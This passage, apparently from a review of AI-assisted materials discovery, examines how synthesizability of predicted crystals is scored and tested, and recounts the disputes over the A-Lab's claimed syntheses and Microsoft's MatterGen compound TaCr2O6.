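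A list of candidates can be valuable even if many of its entries are wrong, as long as it directs researchers to better experiments than they would otherwise have tried. Each wrong entry wastes one attempt. Cheetham and Seshadri studied past breakthroughs and found that most came from exploring known compounds, so a larger stock of plausible compounds should help. Schoop would instead prefer better predictions of the properties of known compounds. Cheetham told 404 Media that he would not search through more than two million compositions for a material to do a particular job. A computer can, but its results will be only as good as the structures it starts from.

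How much disorder matters therefore depends on the property. Jakob and colleagues stress that ordered predictions can still give a useful rough estimate of how the disordered compound will behave. But for properties that depend on symmetry, the estimate can be completely wrong. A crystal with a centre of symmetry cannot be piezoelectric, meaning it cannot produce a voltage when squeezed. The ordered TbSmSeO₂ has no such centre, so a search for piezoelectric materials might select it, but the blend that would probably form has one. Jakob and colleagues also mention LiMoN₂, which another group's computer search had identified as a promising superconductor. That group later found positional disorder in the compound, which spoils its superconductivity.

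## Predicting whether a compound can be made

A crystal with a low computed energy may never form, for several reasons including disorder. A compound is synthesizable if somebody can make it with available methods, whereas the energy above hull measures only its stability at absolute zero.

A compound can fail that test and still exist. Diamond has more energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but its atoms are too strongly bonded to rearrange. A compound can also pass the test and still not form, because the reaction stalls or a competing product forms first. *Closed‐Loop Solid‐State Synthesis Planning for Materials Discovery With Large Language Models* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the oxide Sr₂FeMoO₆. Heating all its ingredients together produces unwanted SrMoO₄, so chemists get the pure compound by reacting the strontium and iron ingredients first and then adding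 molybdenum oxides.

Temperature and pressure also change which phase is most stable. The difference in free energy between two phases is

ΔG = ΔE − TΔS + PΔV

where ΔE, ΔS and ΔV are their differences in energy, entropy and volume. Sun, Dacek and colleagues (2016), in *The thermodynamic scale of inorganic crystalline metastability*, estimate the size of these effects. At 1,000 K, an entropy difference of 10 joules per kelvin per mole of atoms is worth 0.10 eV/atom. At 10 gigapascals, a volume difference of 2 Å³ per atom is worth about 0.12 eV/atom. For oxides, the oxygen in the furnace matters too. A tenfold rise in its pressure at 1,000 K favours oxygen-rich compounds by about 0.10 eV for each extra oxygen atom.

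Sun and colleagues propose that most metastable compounds formed under conditions where they were the most stable phase, then persisted when those conditions changed. If so, a crystal that is not the most stable phase under any conditions may be impossible to make, however low its energy. They accept that some synthesis routes may not fit this rule.

### What a cutoff of 0.1 eV/atom keeps and loses

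Sun and colleagues computed the energy above hull of 29,902 observed crystals. About half were metastable, with a median of 0.015 eV/atom and a 90th percentile of 0.067 eV/atom. The usual cutoff of 0.1 eV/atom therefore keeps the great majority of known compounds.

The cutoff works less well for nitrides, whose strong bonds can hold atoms in unfavourable arrangements. The median for metastable nitrides was 0.063 eV/atom and the 90th percentile was 0.195, so the cutoff would reject somewhere between a tenth and a half of them. These figures leave out the highest-energy fifth of the metastable entries, because manual checks suggested that many of them were theoretical or faulty. If any of the excluded entries are real compounds, the cutoff performs worse than these figures suggest.

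The cutoff also lets in many crystals that nobody has made. Sun and colleagues generated hypothetical structures for well-studied oxides such as ZnO, TiO₂ and Fe₂O₃, and found many with energies as low as those of the known forms. Chemists have made these oxides under such varied conditions that the unobserved forms probably cannot be made.

Aykol, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2018) used the energy of each chemical system's amorphous, or glassy, state to derive an upper limit on the energy of crystals that can be made. The limit agreed with what chemists know about more than 700 crystal forms in 41 systems. It can rule out candidates above it, but a crystal below it may still be impossible to make.

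### Charge rules and positive–unlabelled learning

The simplest method is a charge-balance rule, which needs only a compound's formula. *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (Park and Walsh, 2026) applied one such rule, SMACT, to every two- and three-element formula with up to eight atoms of each element. About 8 million of the three-element formulas (16%) passed. The rule rejected 64% of the two-element formulas already in the Materials Project. Many of those are probably alloys, in which charges need not balance.

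Other methods learn from compounds that chemists have made, but the literature contains almost no confirmed failures. Positive–unlabelled learning treats compounds that have been made as positives and all others as unlabelled. A program draws a random sample of unlabelled compounds, temporarily labels them failures, and trains a classifier to separate them from the positives. It repeats this with new samples, 100 times in Park and Walsh's case, and averages the scores. A makeable compound that nobody has made is mislabelled in only some of the rounds, which limits the effect of the error.

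*Bridging the Synthesizability Gap in Perovskites by Combining Computations, Literature Data* (2025) explains that researchers can directly measure only recall, because they have no confirmed examples of compounds that can't be made. A model that accepted every compound would have perfect recall. *SynCoTrain* (2024) reports recall of 95–97% and accepts 21% of the unlabelled crystals, but nobody knows how many of those can be made.

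Park and Walsh estimate precision with the formula

precision = α × (share of made compounds accepted) / (share of unlabelled compounds accepted)

where α is the assumed share of unlabelled compounds that are makeable. They take α = 0.081 from earlier work and set the threshold so that the model accepts 8.1% of the unlabelled compounds. Precision and recall are then equal.

The baseline model scored 0.470 when the unlabelled compounds came from the Materials Project. Adding compounds from OQMD raised the score to 0.831, although the number of made compounds barely changed. The added compounds must have been easier to tell apart from made ones, so the higher score does not mean the model is better at the hard cases.

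Park and Walsh's own model, ChronoSyn, also learns the order in which chemists reported compounds. This raised the two scores to 0.524 and 0.873.

Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, combine a network that takes the formula as input with one that takes the structure. They trained both on the Materials Project, treating a composition as unmakeable if the database marked every structure with that composition as theoretical. The combined model had a precision of 0.764, compared with 0.534 for an energy-above-hull cutoff of 0.05 eV/atom, which had almost the same recall.

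### Language models and recipe models

In *Is Large Language Model All You Need to Predict the Synthesizability*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a LLaMA language model to classify crystals as synthesizable or not. The input is a line of text giving the space group, cell dimensions and atomic positions. Their system, CSLLM, correctly classified 98.6% of the test crystals.

The positives were 70,120 ordered crystals from the ICSD. For negatives, the team used an earlier positive–unlabelled model to score 1.4 million crystals and took the 80,000 with the lowest scores. The test therefore contains few borderline negatives and none from failed experiments. Much of the accuracy reflects agreement with the earlier model about the crystals it scored lowest.

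Song and colleagues also report that CSLLM far outperforms the convex hull. But they counted only how many synthesized crystals each method accepted, and their hull test required an energy above hull of exactly zero. About half of known compounds fail that test.

Jeon and colleagues tested CSLLM and another fine-tuned model, StructLLM, on four compounds that they later made. CSLLM predicted that all four could be made. StructLLM predicted this for only two and classed the other two as unknown or unlikely, although another group had already made one of them.

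Other models predict how to make a compound. They usually take its formula and output the starting materials, sometimes with heating conditions. CSLLM's version matched the published starting materials for 80.2% of solid-state recipes, in which chemists heat mixed powders, but for only 39.7% of recipes that use solutions. Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* that general-purpose models could do this without special training, though less accurately.

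Jeon and colleagues built a recipe generator that retrieves similar procedures from 4,407 papers and adapts them. These tests all use recipes that worked, so a model can do well on them and still confidently produce a recipe for a compound that cannot exist.

| Method | Input | Output | Reported result | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACT | Formula | Pass or fail | Passes 36% of two-element and 67% of three-element formulas | Formulas in the Materials Project |
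| ChronoSyn | Formula | Score from 0 to 1 | Estimated precision and recall of 0.524 or 0.873 | Held-out compositions, with two unlabelled pools |
| *SynCoTrain* | Structure | Score from 0 to 1 | Recall of 95–97% | Made crystals |
| Prein and colleagues' combined model | Formula and structure | Ranking | Precision 0.764, recall 0.816 | Held-out Materials Project compositions |
| CSLLM, synthesizability | Structure as text | True or false | 98.6% accuracy | ICSD crystals and an earlier model's rejections |
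| CSLLM, starting materials | Formula | Starting materials | 80.2% exact matches | Held-out solid-state recipes |
| General language models | Target compound | Starting materials | 53.8% on the first answer, 66.8% within five | 1,000 held-out reactions |
| Jeon and colleagues' generator | Target and constraints | Full recipe | Exact starting materials in about 41% of cases | 128 recent papers |

### What the missing failures do to the scores

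Without confirmed failures, measured accuracy can be too high or too low. If a model accepts a compound that could be made but hasn't been, the test may count a correct answer as an error. Prein and colleagues therefore regard their precision as a conservative estimate.

In datasets of made and unmade compounds, most of the unmade ones come from computer searches, and they differ from the made ones in ways that have little to do with whether chemists could make them. A model can score well by recognising the kinds of compounds that chemists have chosen to study, so its score overstates how well it predicts whether an unfamiliar compound can be made.

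A test that split compounds by report date suggests that the inflation is serious. Park and Walsh trained models on compounds reported up to 2018, then mixed 363 compounds reported later with 10,765 that remained unreported. A random selection of 100 would include about three of the later compounds. The baseline's top 100 also included three, and ChronoSyn's included seven. These counts are too small to compare the models with confidence, but they suggest much weaker performance than the scores of 0.831 and 0.873.

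Checks against later papers can also mislead if they report only successes. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports two high-scoring compounds that other groups made in 2025. Two successes are weak evidence without a count of the high-scoring compounds that have not been made.

Publishing failed attempts would help, but a failed recipe does not prove that a compound cannot be made. Metni and colleagues think researchers would probably have to try all the possible conditions, sometimes with several techniques, before they could be confident of that.

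### Predictions tested in the laboratory

Prein and colleagues applied their score to 4.4 million computed crystals. They narrowed the best candidates to oxides without toxic or platinum-group elements, then used a web-searching language model and expert judgement to remove known or unrealistic compounds. They tried to make 24 targets in three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and seven of the other 16 contained the target.

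This is a success rate of 44% for the measured samples, or 29% for all attempts, but few of the successes were new. Among the seven successes and the two samples that formed a structure other than the target, only three compounds had no matching structure in the ICSD. One of the three, Y₂MnFeO₆, made up 3.3% of its sample.

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed on or near the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and compared the diffraction patterns with both ordered and disordered models.

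| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| Predicted lowest-energy structure | 6 |
| Another ordered structure of the same compound | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Other disordered mixture | 1 |
| Separation into several phases | 11 |
| Predicted structure absent, product unidentified | 4 |

Three of the eight successes were already known, and three were compounds that nobody had reported in any form: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. For three of the ten disordered results, the data could not rule out the predicted order. Iron and cobalt, for example, scatter X-rays almost identically.

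Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. The network that Jakob and colleagues trained to predict disorder was more informative. It gave 14 targets a disorder probability above 0.5, and none of those formed an ordered structure.

Eleven targets had a disorder probability below 0.2, lay below the OQMD hull and showed no vibration that would make the structure collapse. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues found this combination of criteria after seeing the results, so it will probably be less accurate on new targets.

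Earlier hit rates ranged from 15 of 16 targets for Gautier's group to none of 15 for Narayan's group, according to work cited by Di Gianluca and colleagues. Gautier's group searched one well-understood family of compounds, and the group's six purest products lay at least 0.13 eV/atom below the hull, several times DFT's typical error for competing compounds. The A-Lab's corrected count of 36 successes from 57 targets is not directly comparable, because it includes partly disordered versions of the targets.

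Researchers who try too few recipes may also record a failure for a compound that can be made. Jeon and colleagues made all three of their unreported targets, but only by revising the recipes. Their generator's first recipe for LiCr(SeO₃)₂, at 600 °C, produced none of the compound. At 450 °C they got the compound mixed with impurities, and at 400 °C they got only the compound. They counted a compound as unreported if it was absent from the Materials Project, which is a weak test of novelty.

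### Toyota's calcium ruthenate

Montoya, Grimley and colleagues (2024), in *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide*, describe the human work behind one discovery. The project, led from the Toyota Research Institute, used a program called CAMD to choose and run DFT calculations on 192 combinations of two metals with oxygen. People then picked six to try, weighing the number of predicted phases against toxicity, earlier exploration and possible uses. They included calcium, palladium and oxygen despite weak predictions because palladium is a common catalyst.

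The team chose two predicted compounds from each set and heated the ingredients while recording diffraction patterns. None of the 12 predicted compounds appeared. Many of them required a precious metal to give up an unusual number of electrons, which can take far more oxygen pressure than an ordinary furnace provides. The team switched from air to pure oxygen in some follow-up experiments, but that raises oxygen's chemical potential by only about 0.07 eV per atom at 1,000 K.

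The mixtures of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen produced two unfamiliar diffraction patterns. The researchers isolated only one of the phases. They changed the starting materials, repeatedly ground the powder and heated it within a narrow temperature window around 550 °C, and washed out leftover calcium oxide with water. Neither of the predicted structures fitted this phase well, and the best match was a stretched form of the known compound CaRuO₃. Electron microscopy gave a ratio of about 1.6 calcium atoms to each ruthenium atom, and magnetic measurements also differed from those of ordinary CaRuO₃.

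Montoya and colleagues count both phases as discoveries and credit CAMD with pointing them to a promising set of elements. They conclude, however, that AI had not yet made the process faster than a normal search. CAMD's learning methods date from 2020, and newer models would probably predict energies better. But most of the work described here came after the predictions, and better energies would not have isolated or identified the phase.

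### Could a generator exploit a synthesizability score?

A synthesizability score could become another proxy reward that a generator learns to exploit. Direct evidence is scarce, because researchers have mostly applied these scores after generation. Metni and colleagues describe building them into generators as a future challenge. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* comes closer by using a score to guide a structure search. The search recovered 13 known selenides, but that result does not show what happens when a search maximizes the score.

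The best available evidence comes from trying to make compounds selected by a score. Before building their combined model, Prein and colleagues chose nine targets with a score based only on the formula, and none formed. Most were unrealistic structures of well-known compounds, which the score could not penalise because it is the same for every arrangement of the atoms. The score also favoured complicated orderings of similar metals, such as ScTa₅Nb₆Tc₁₂. A score based only on structure removed these candidates but favoured implausible chemistry, such as AsH₄F₇.

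Choosing the highest-scoring candidates from a fixed list was therefore enough to expose both weaknesses. Training a generator on either score would probably make candidates with misleadingly high scores more common. Requiring high scores from both models removed the obvious errors, and seven of the 16 measured targets then formed. Experts also screened those targets, which may have contributed to the improvement.

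Even the combined score could conflict with the search for new materials, because it favours compounds similar to ones chemists have already made. Most of Prein and colleagues' successes shared a structure with a known compound. Rewarding a generator for both synthesizability and novelty would encourage small changes to familiar compounds, just large enough to pass the novelty test. Artificially ordered crystals such as GNoME's TbSmSeO₂ could meet both criteria.

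## When the laboratory is automated too

An experiment should settle whether a predicted crystal exists, but the material that comes out of the furnace still has to be identified. In the A-Lab, Berkeley's robotic laboratory, software identified the material by comparing measured X-ray patterns with patterns calculated from known and predicted structures. The dispute over the A-Lab's results is mostly about that comparison.

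### What an X-ray pattern shows

In powder X-ray diffraction (PXRD), a beam of X-rays hits a powder of tiny crystals that point in every direction. The atoms in each crystal lie in evenly spaced parallel planes. A set of planes reflects strongly only at the angle where the waves from neighbouring planes arrive in step. For planes a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, Bragg's law gives this angle as

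λ = 2d sin θ

where 2θ is the angle between the incoming and reflected beams. A detector records the intensity at each value of 2θ, which produces a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where.

An X-ray diffraction pattern can show whether the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄, a magnesium nickel oxide that was one of the A-Lab's targets, are ordered. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate positions in a cubic cell, and planes containing only magnesium and oxygen alternate with planes that also contain nickel. Because the planes differ, they produce a peak corresponding to the full cell width of 4.203 Å. With the usual copper X-ray source (λ = 1.541 Å), sin θ is 0.183 and the peak appears at 2θ = 21.1°. If the two metals share positions at random, all the planes are the same on average,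 so the reflections from alternate planes cancel exactly and this peak is absent.

This test works poorly for elements with similar numbers of electrons, because X-rays scatter off electrons. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so swapping them barely changes the pattern.

### What Rietveld refinement fits

To analyse a whole pattern, researchers propose a list of phases with a structure for each, and a program calculates the pattern that this mixture would give. Rietveld refinement then adjusts the model to minimise

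Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at the ith angle, cᵢ is the calculated one, and wᵢ gives more weight to more precise measurements. The adjustable parameters include the background, the amount of each phase, the cell dimensions and the shape of the peaks. Researchers may also adjust the positions of the atoms, how far they vibrate, and the fraction of each site that an element occupies.

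Three statistics describe the result:

- R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ] is the misfit as a fraction of the measured signal.
- χ² = (R_wp / R_exp)², where R_exp is the misfit expected from random noise in the X-ray counts. A value near 1 means that the model fits about as well as the noise allows.
- R_Bragg compares the measured and calculated peak intensities for a single phase.

All three measure the gap between two curves, and none gives the probability that the structure is correct. A powder pattern reduces a three-dimensional arrangement to a single line, so different structures can have the same pattern. Adding parameters also tends to improve the fit, even when the extra detail isn't real. This gives ordered models an advantage over disordered ones, because they are less symmetrical and so have more parameters.

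*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing the more symmetrical structure when two models fit the data about equally well. It also notes that chemical societies expect a separate measurement of a new compound's composition. That measurement usually requires a nearly pure sample, because most methods give only an average over everything in the powder.

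### From target to verdict in the A-Lab

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain how they chose the targets in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the corrected version of the A-Lab paper. They started with Materials Project compounds marked as theoretical and within 0.01 eV/atom of the hull. They removed compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, along with any compositions they found in a handbook or in recipes extracted from about 24,000 papers. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 should survive in air, and the laboratory could readily get the ingredients for 57.

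"Theoretical" here meant that the compound had no matching entry in the ICSD. But Leeman and colleagues point out that the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. A compound that chemists had made in disordered form could therefore be listed there as an ordered crystal that nobody had made.

The supplement by Szymanski and colleagues shows how the A-Lab's language-processing model proposed recipes for the phosphate MgNi(PO₃)₄. The first recipe used the sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus that were most common in published syntheses. For the second, the model found the most similar compound in the literature, BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, and replaced its barium source with nickel oxide. Another model suggested a temperature for each recipe, and the laboratory used the rounded average, 900 °C, for all.

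The robots heated each mixture for four hours and measured the product's diffraction pattern in an eight-minute scan.

A neural network identified the phases. For each target, the researchers trained a new version on simulated patterns of ICSD compounds that shared the target's elements, and on the target's predicted pattern. The prediction came from DFT, which overestimates the volume of a unit cell by about 4% on average and so puts the peaks at slightly wrong angles. Another set of networks corrected the volume, reducing the average error to 1.8%.

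A second program then ran the Rietveld refinement. Szymanski and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reducing the misfit. This reward is a proxy, since a better fit does not always mean a more accurate structure. They trained the program on eight patterns from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. Together, the A-Lab's targets contained 33 elements, and many of its products were mixtures.

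The refinement could also change the cell dimensions by up to 10% before the program reset them. Some freedom was necessary because DFT gets cell sizes slightly wrong. But the cells of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide differ in width by only 1%, so a fit with this much freedom could easily misidentify a known compound as a closely related target.

If the target made up more than half the product by weight, the A-Lab stopped. Otherwise, an algorithm used the results to choose a different recipe. For the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first recipes produced two intermediate compounds that would release only 0.008 eV/atom by reacting to form the target. The algorithm found a route through another intermediate that would release 0.077 eV/atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. Overall, the algorithm improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all.

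Repeated attempts also give the software more chances to wrongly report success. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target. If the software wrongly reported success 5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, six attempts would give a 26% chance of at least one false success. Nobody has measured the real rate, and mistakes on the same target would probably not be independent.

In the original paper, Szymanski and colleagues counted 41 of 58 targets as successes, or 71%. Of the 355 recipes they tried, 37% worked. Researchers made two more targets by reheating samples by hand, which brought the total to 43.

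### Four kinds of error

The chemist Robert Palgrave publicly criticised the analysis within days of publication. He and Leslie Schoop then led the fuller audit by Leeman and colleagues. The team examined all 43 compounds and counted errors in 36. These were the 34 that the A-Lab made with a reported purity above 50% and the two made with human help.

| Error | What was wrong | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
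|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | The calculated pattern was too far from the measured one to identify the product or its purity | 18 |
| Changed structure | The structure used in the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of order | The target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the data did not show the order | 24 |
| Already reported | The ICSD already contained the compound | 3 |

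Of the 36 compounds, 35 had at least one error, and many had more than one. The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, which geologists reported as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in 2023, after the Berkeley team had submitted its paper.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, though the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others.

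For Mg₃NiO₄, the measured pattern lacks the peak at 21.1° that the predicted ordered structure would produce. The cell width is also about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's (4.214 Å) to nickel oxide's (4.172 Å), as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The A-Lab's product therefore had the intended composition but not the predicted structure, and chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

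Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ has a known disordered form, reported in 1995. In that form, the diffraction peak at 18.4° should be 33% as high as the tallest peak. The predicted ordering would raise it to 59%. The A-Lab's fitted model greatly overestimated this peak, which is evidence against the ordering.

X-rays can't show whether Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ is ordered or disordered, because the two forms have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the measured pattern with the known disordered compound and some leftover tin oxide. The ordered crystal could still be present, but the pattern isn't evidence for it.

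Leeman and colleagues did not have the original measurements for their audit, so they reconstructed the data from published graphs and had to estimate some of the instrument's settings. They do not claim that their fits are definitive. This uncertainty matters most where they propose a particular mixture of phases, and much less where the A-Lab's own published fit misses a strong peak.

### A test that could only confirm

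Leeman and colleagues object more broadly that the A-Lab used a "positive testing strategy", looking for evidence of the target without properly trying to explain the pattern in other ways. They argue that anyone claiming a new material should first try to fit the pattern with the starting materials, likely contaminants and every known compound that could have formed. If these explain the data, there is no reason to propose a new material.

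The A-Lab's neural network chose among known compounds in the ICSD as well as the target. But the refinement step checked only the phases the network had chosen, without testing whether a different set would fit equally well. The researchers compared the targets with known alternatives by hand only after outsiders had criticised the results.

Their treatment of disorder weakened the test further. When an automatic fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version and fitted that. If the new version had the same composition and basic structure, they still counted it as a success. They therefore did not count the lack of a peak at 21.1° against Mg₃NiO₄, although a peak there would have confirmed it.

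This rule makes sense for testing whether a robot can make a compound with a given composition, but not for testing whether the compound is new, because chemists often already know the disordered version.

### Berkeley's reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a demonstration of robotics, but it doesn't support a claim of discovery, which requires the product to be identified correctly, whether by a person or a machine.

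Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the audit, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach deserved publication in a leading journal. But she said that many of its products had identical diffraction patterns, and that the software had mistaken changes in composition for new compounds.

*Nature* published a correction in 2026. Szymanski and colleagues had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and referees had reviewed the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They dropped the remaining compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues counted errors in.)

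In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the charge about novelty. They now say they meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". Their original paper defined the targets as "new to the lab", but they also wrote in it that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related compound for 44 of the 57 remaining targets.

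Szymanski and colleagues still dispute that the software misidentified most of its products. They say that for each of the 36 confirmed compounds, only fits that include the target are satisfactory. They had the original measurements, so their fits should be more reliable than ones based on published graphs. They concede that many samples contained prominent by-products and that the software may not identify mixtures conclusively, but maintain that it usually identifies the main phase correctly.

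The two sides disagree less than these statements suggest, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as the target. If the A-Lab made the known disordered form of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the Berkeley team would call it a success and Leeman and colleagues a known compound. The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab can often make a compound with the intended composition and basic structure, but it gives no evidence that the predicted ordering formed where Leeman and colleagues found no ordering.

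The A-Lab also found errors in the simulations. Of its 17 failures, the team attributes 11 to slow reactions and three to faulty DFT energies. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT places 0.12 eV/atom above the hull. The experiments suggest that LaMnO₃'s energy is lower than that, in which case La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer count as stable. Another target, YbMoO₄, probably looked stable only because the Materials Project miscalculated the energy of a competing ytterbium oxide. The dispute over disorder hardly affects these findings, because they don't depend on proving that a product is new.

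### How TaCr₂O₆ came to be made

Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft knew about the A-Lab dispute before they published their paper on MatterGen, their crystal generator. The first version of the paper had no laboratory results, and the published peer-review file shows that one referee objected to this and cited Leeman and colleagues' audit. The referee said that a crystal's absence from the team's reference database was "certainly not enough" to make it novel.

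The team responded with a new structure matcher that recognises when an ordered crystal is a version of a known disordered one. The team also added 117,700 disordered ICSD structures to its reference data and had a laboratory try to make four of MatterGen's proposals. The one attempt that worked produced a tantalum chromium oxide, proposed as TaCr₂O₆, in which the two metals shared positions at random. Zeni and colleagues told the referees that this material was novel.

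A fourth referee, who reviewed the synthesis, found that chemists had already made one of the failed targets, Cr₂MoO₆, at high pressure in 1978. The matcher had passed it as new because the ICSD did not list it.

The same referee questioned the charges in TaCr₂O₆. If chromium has its usual charge of +3, tantalum would need +6, which is not stable. The researchers then measured the charges with X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy and found Ta⁵⁺, Cr³⁺ and Cr⁴⁺. These would balance if half the chromium is Cr⁴⁺, since 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, which offsets the −12 from six oxygen ions. The referee replied that Cr⁴⁺ is uncommon. The team pointed to CrO₂, a well-known Cr⁴⁺ compound with the same crystal structure, called rutile.

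### A known family of oxides

Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the sample belongs to a known solid solution, a family of crystals in which the proportions of two elements can vary continuously. Tantalum and chromium form rutile oxides in which tantalum makes up anywhere from none of the metal atoms (CrO₂) to about 65% of them. Chemists reported the version with equal amounts of the two metals, TaCrO₄, in 1971 and solved its structure in 1972.

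That structure was in MatterGen's reference data. The two published structures give different coordinates for the oxygen atoms, but after a 90° rotation the positions agree within the measurement error. The cell dimensions differ by no more than 0.6%. Juelsholt blames the failed match on disorder and the arbitrary choice of unit cell. The different proportions of tantalum and chromium may also have contributed. He did not test the matcher to find the cause.

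Juelsholt then refitted Microsoft's published diffraction pattern, starting from the structure of TaCrO₄.

| | Zeni and colleagues' fit | Juelsholt's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂ | Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| χ² | 3.596 | 1.508 |
| Atomic displacement parameters | Zero | Adjusted to fit the data |

The displacement parameters describe how far atoms move around their average positions. This motion weakens the peaks, especially at high angles. A value of zero means the atoms don't move, which is physically impossible. A fit can partly compensate for this mistake by changing the proportion of each metal on the shared sites, so the composition can be wrong even when the curves match fairly well.

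Juelsholt considers this the source of the different composition, but his own check suggests it is not the whole explanation. When he fixed the displacement parameters at about a tenth of his fitted value, the share of tantalum fell only from 43% to 41%. He also applied a variable-slit correction, without which he could not get realistic displacement parameters. Zeni and colleagues had not described the instrument, so he had to guess that this correction was appropriate. He accepts that his composition may also be wrong and recommends remeasuring the sample.

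The amounts of the two phases do not settle the question either. If the starting powders contained two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, the products should too. The phases add up to a ratio of about 2.1 in Zeni and colleagues' fit and 1.8 in Juelsholt's, and modest errors in the amount of impurity could explain either difference from 2. In Juelsholt's fit, the impurity contains much of the chromium missing from the main phase.

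The charge measurements might be more informative. If all the tantalum is Ta⁵⁺, half the chromium should be Cr⁴⁺ in Zeni and colleagues' composition, but only about a quarter in Juelsholt's. The Microsoft team detected both kinds of chromium, which is consistent with either composition. Measuring the ratio between them could distinguish the compositions, although the method mainly samples the surface.

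### Whether TaCr₂O₆ counts as new

Even if Zeni and colleagues have the composition right, their sample falls within the known solid solution. Juelsholt acknowledges that nobody had reported that exact composition. But he argues that a new point in a known series is an important discovery only if it lies in an unexplored region or has unusually good properties. Otherwise, a generator could produce endless "new" compounds by changing the proportions slightly.

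The sample's bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, does not clearly distinguish it from the known compound TaCrO₄. MatterGen's target was 200 gigapascals. Juelsholt gives the published measurement for the sample as 169 and the value for TaCrO₄ as 181, which is closer to the target. The team's earlier estimate of 158 had an uncertainty of 11, so a difference of 12 is not strong evidence that either compound is better. The result does show that MatterGen proposed a material that could be made and had roughly the requested property, though a search of known rutile oxides could have found one too.

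Some of Juelsholt's criticism goes too far. His subtitle says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", but the compound it proposed, TaCr₂O₆, closely resembles the training structures he identifies as TaCrO₄ and has a different ratio of metals. He also argues that a good model should have predicted TaCrO₄ because it resists compression more strongly, but the researchers had asked for a particular value, not the highest possible one. Apart from some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had described as probably disordered, he found no other previously reported compounds among MatterGen's public predictions.

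Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. In the peer-review file, they had described the synthesis as "only a proof of concept" and said they were not claiming the material was useful. That modest position does not address the objection about novelty.

The case also shows the limits of peer review. The referees' questions led to the disorder matcher, the synthesis and the charge measurements. But the referee who reviewed the synthesis made five comments, covering charges, an earlier report and milling conditions, and did not mention the displacement parameters. Juelsholt found the zeros in a refinement file that Microsoft had made public. Without that file, outsiders would have found it much harder to spot the mistake.

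### Better automatic analysis

Newer software addresses the confirm-only problem. Dara, a program Ceder's group published in 2026, searches combinations of candidate phases that could explain a diffraction pattern and refines the promising ones. It can return more than one answer when the data fit several, and a person can then choose another measurement to distinguish between them. For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, reporting both the ordered and disordered forms would have been more accurate than announcing only the ordered one.

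A program like this can still choose only from its list of candidate structures. If the list has no disordered phases, the program may select a wrong ordered structure as the best match. Di Gianluca and colleagues avoided this in their laboratory tests by fitting both ordered and disordered versions of each target.

Better fitting also can't recover information that the X-ray data don't contain. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future robotic laboratories. Electron microscopes can measure the composition of individual grains, which helps when the powder is a mixture. Neutrons can often distinguish elements that look alike in X-ray data, because they scatter from nuclei rather than electrons.

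According to Scientific American, the A-Lab is also installing a furnace system that will follow reactions as they happen. Until now its researchers have seen only the ingredients and the final product. Watching the intermediate compounds form could help rule out some explanations of a pattern, because a known compound that appears early in a reaction may still be there at the end.

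## Designing checks that survive optimisation

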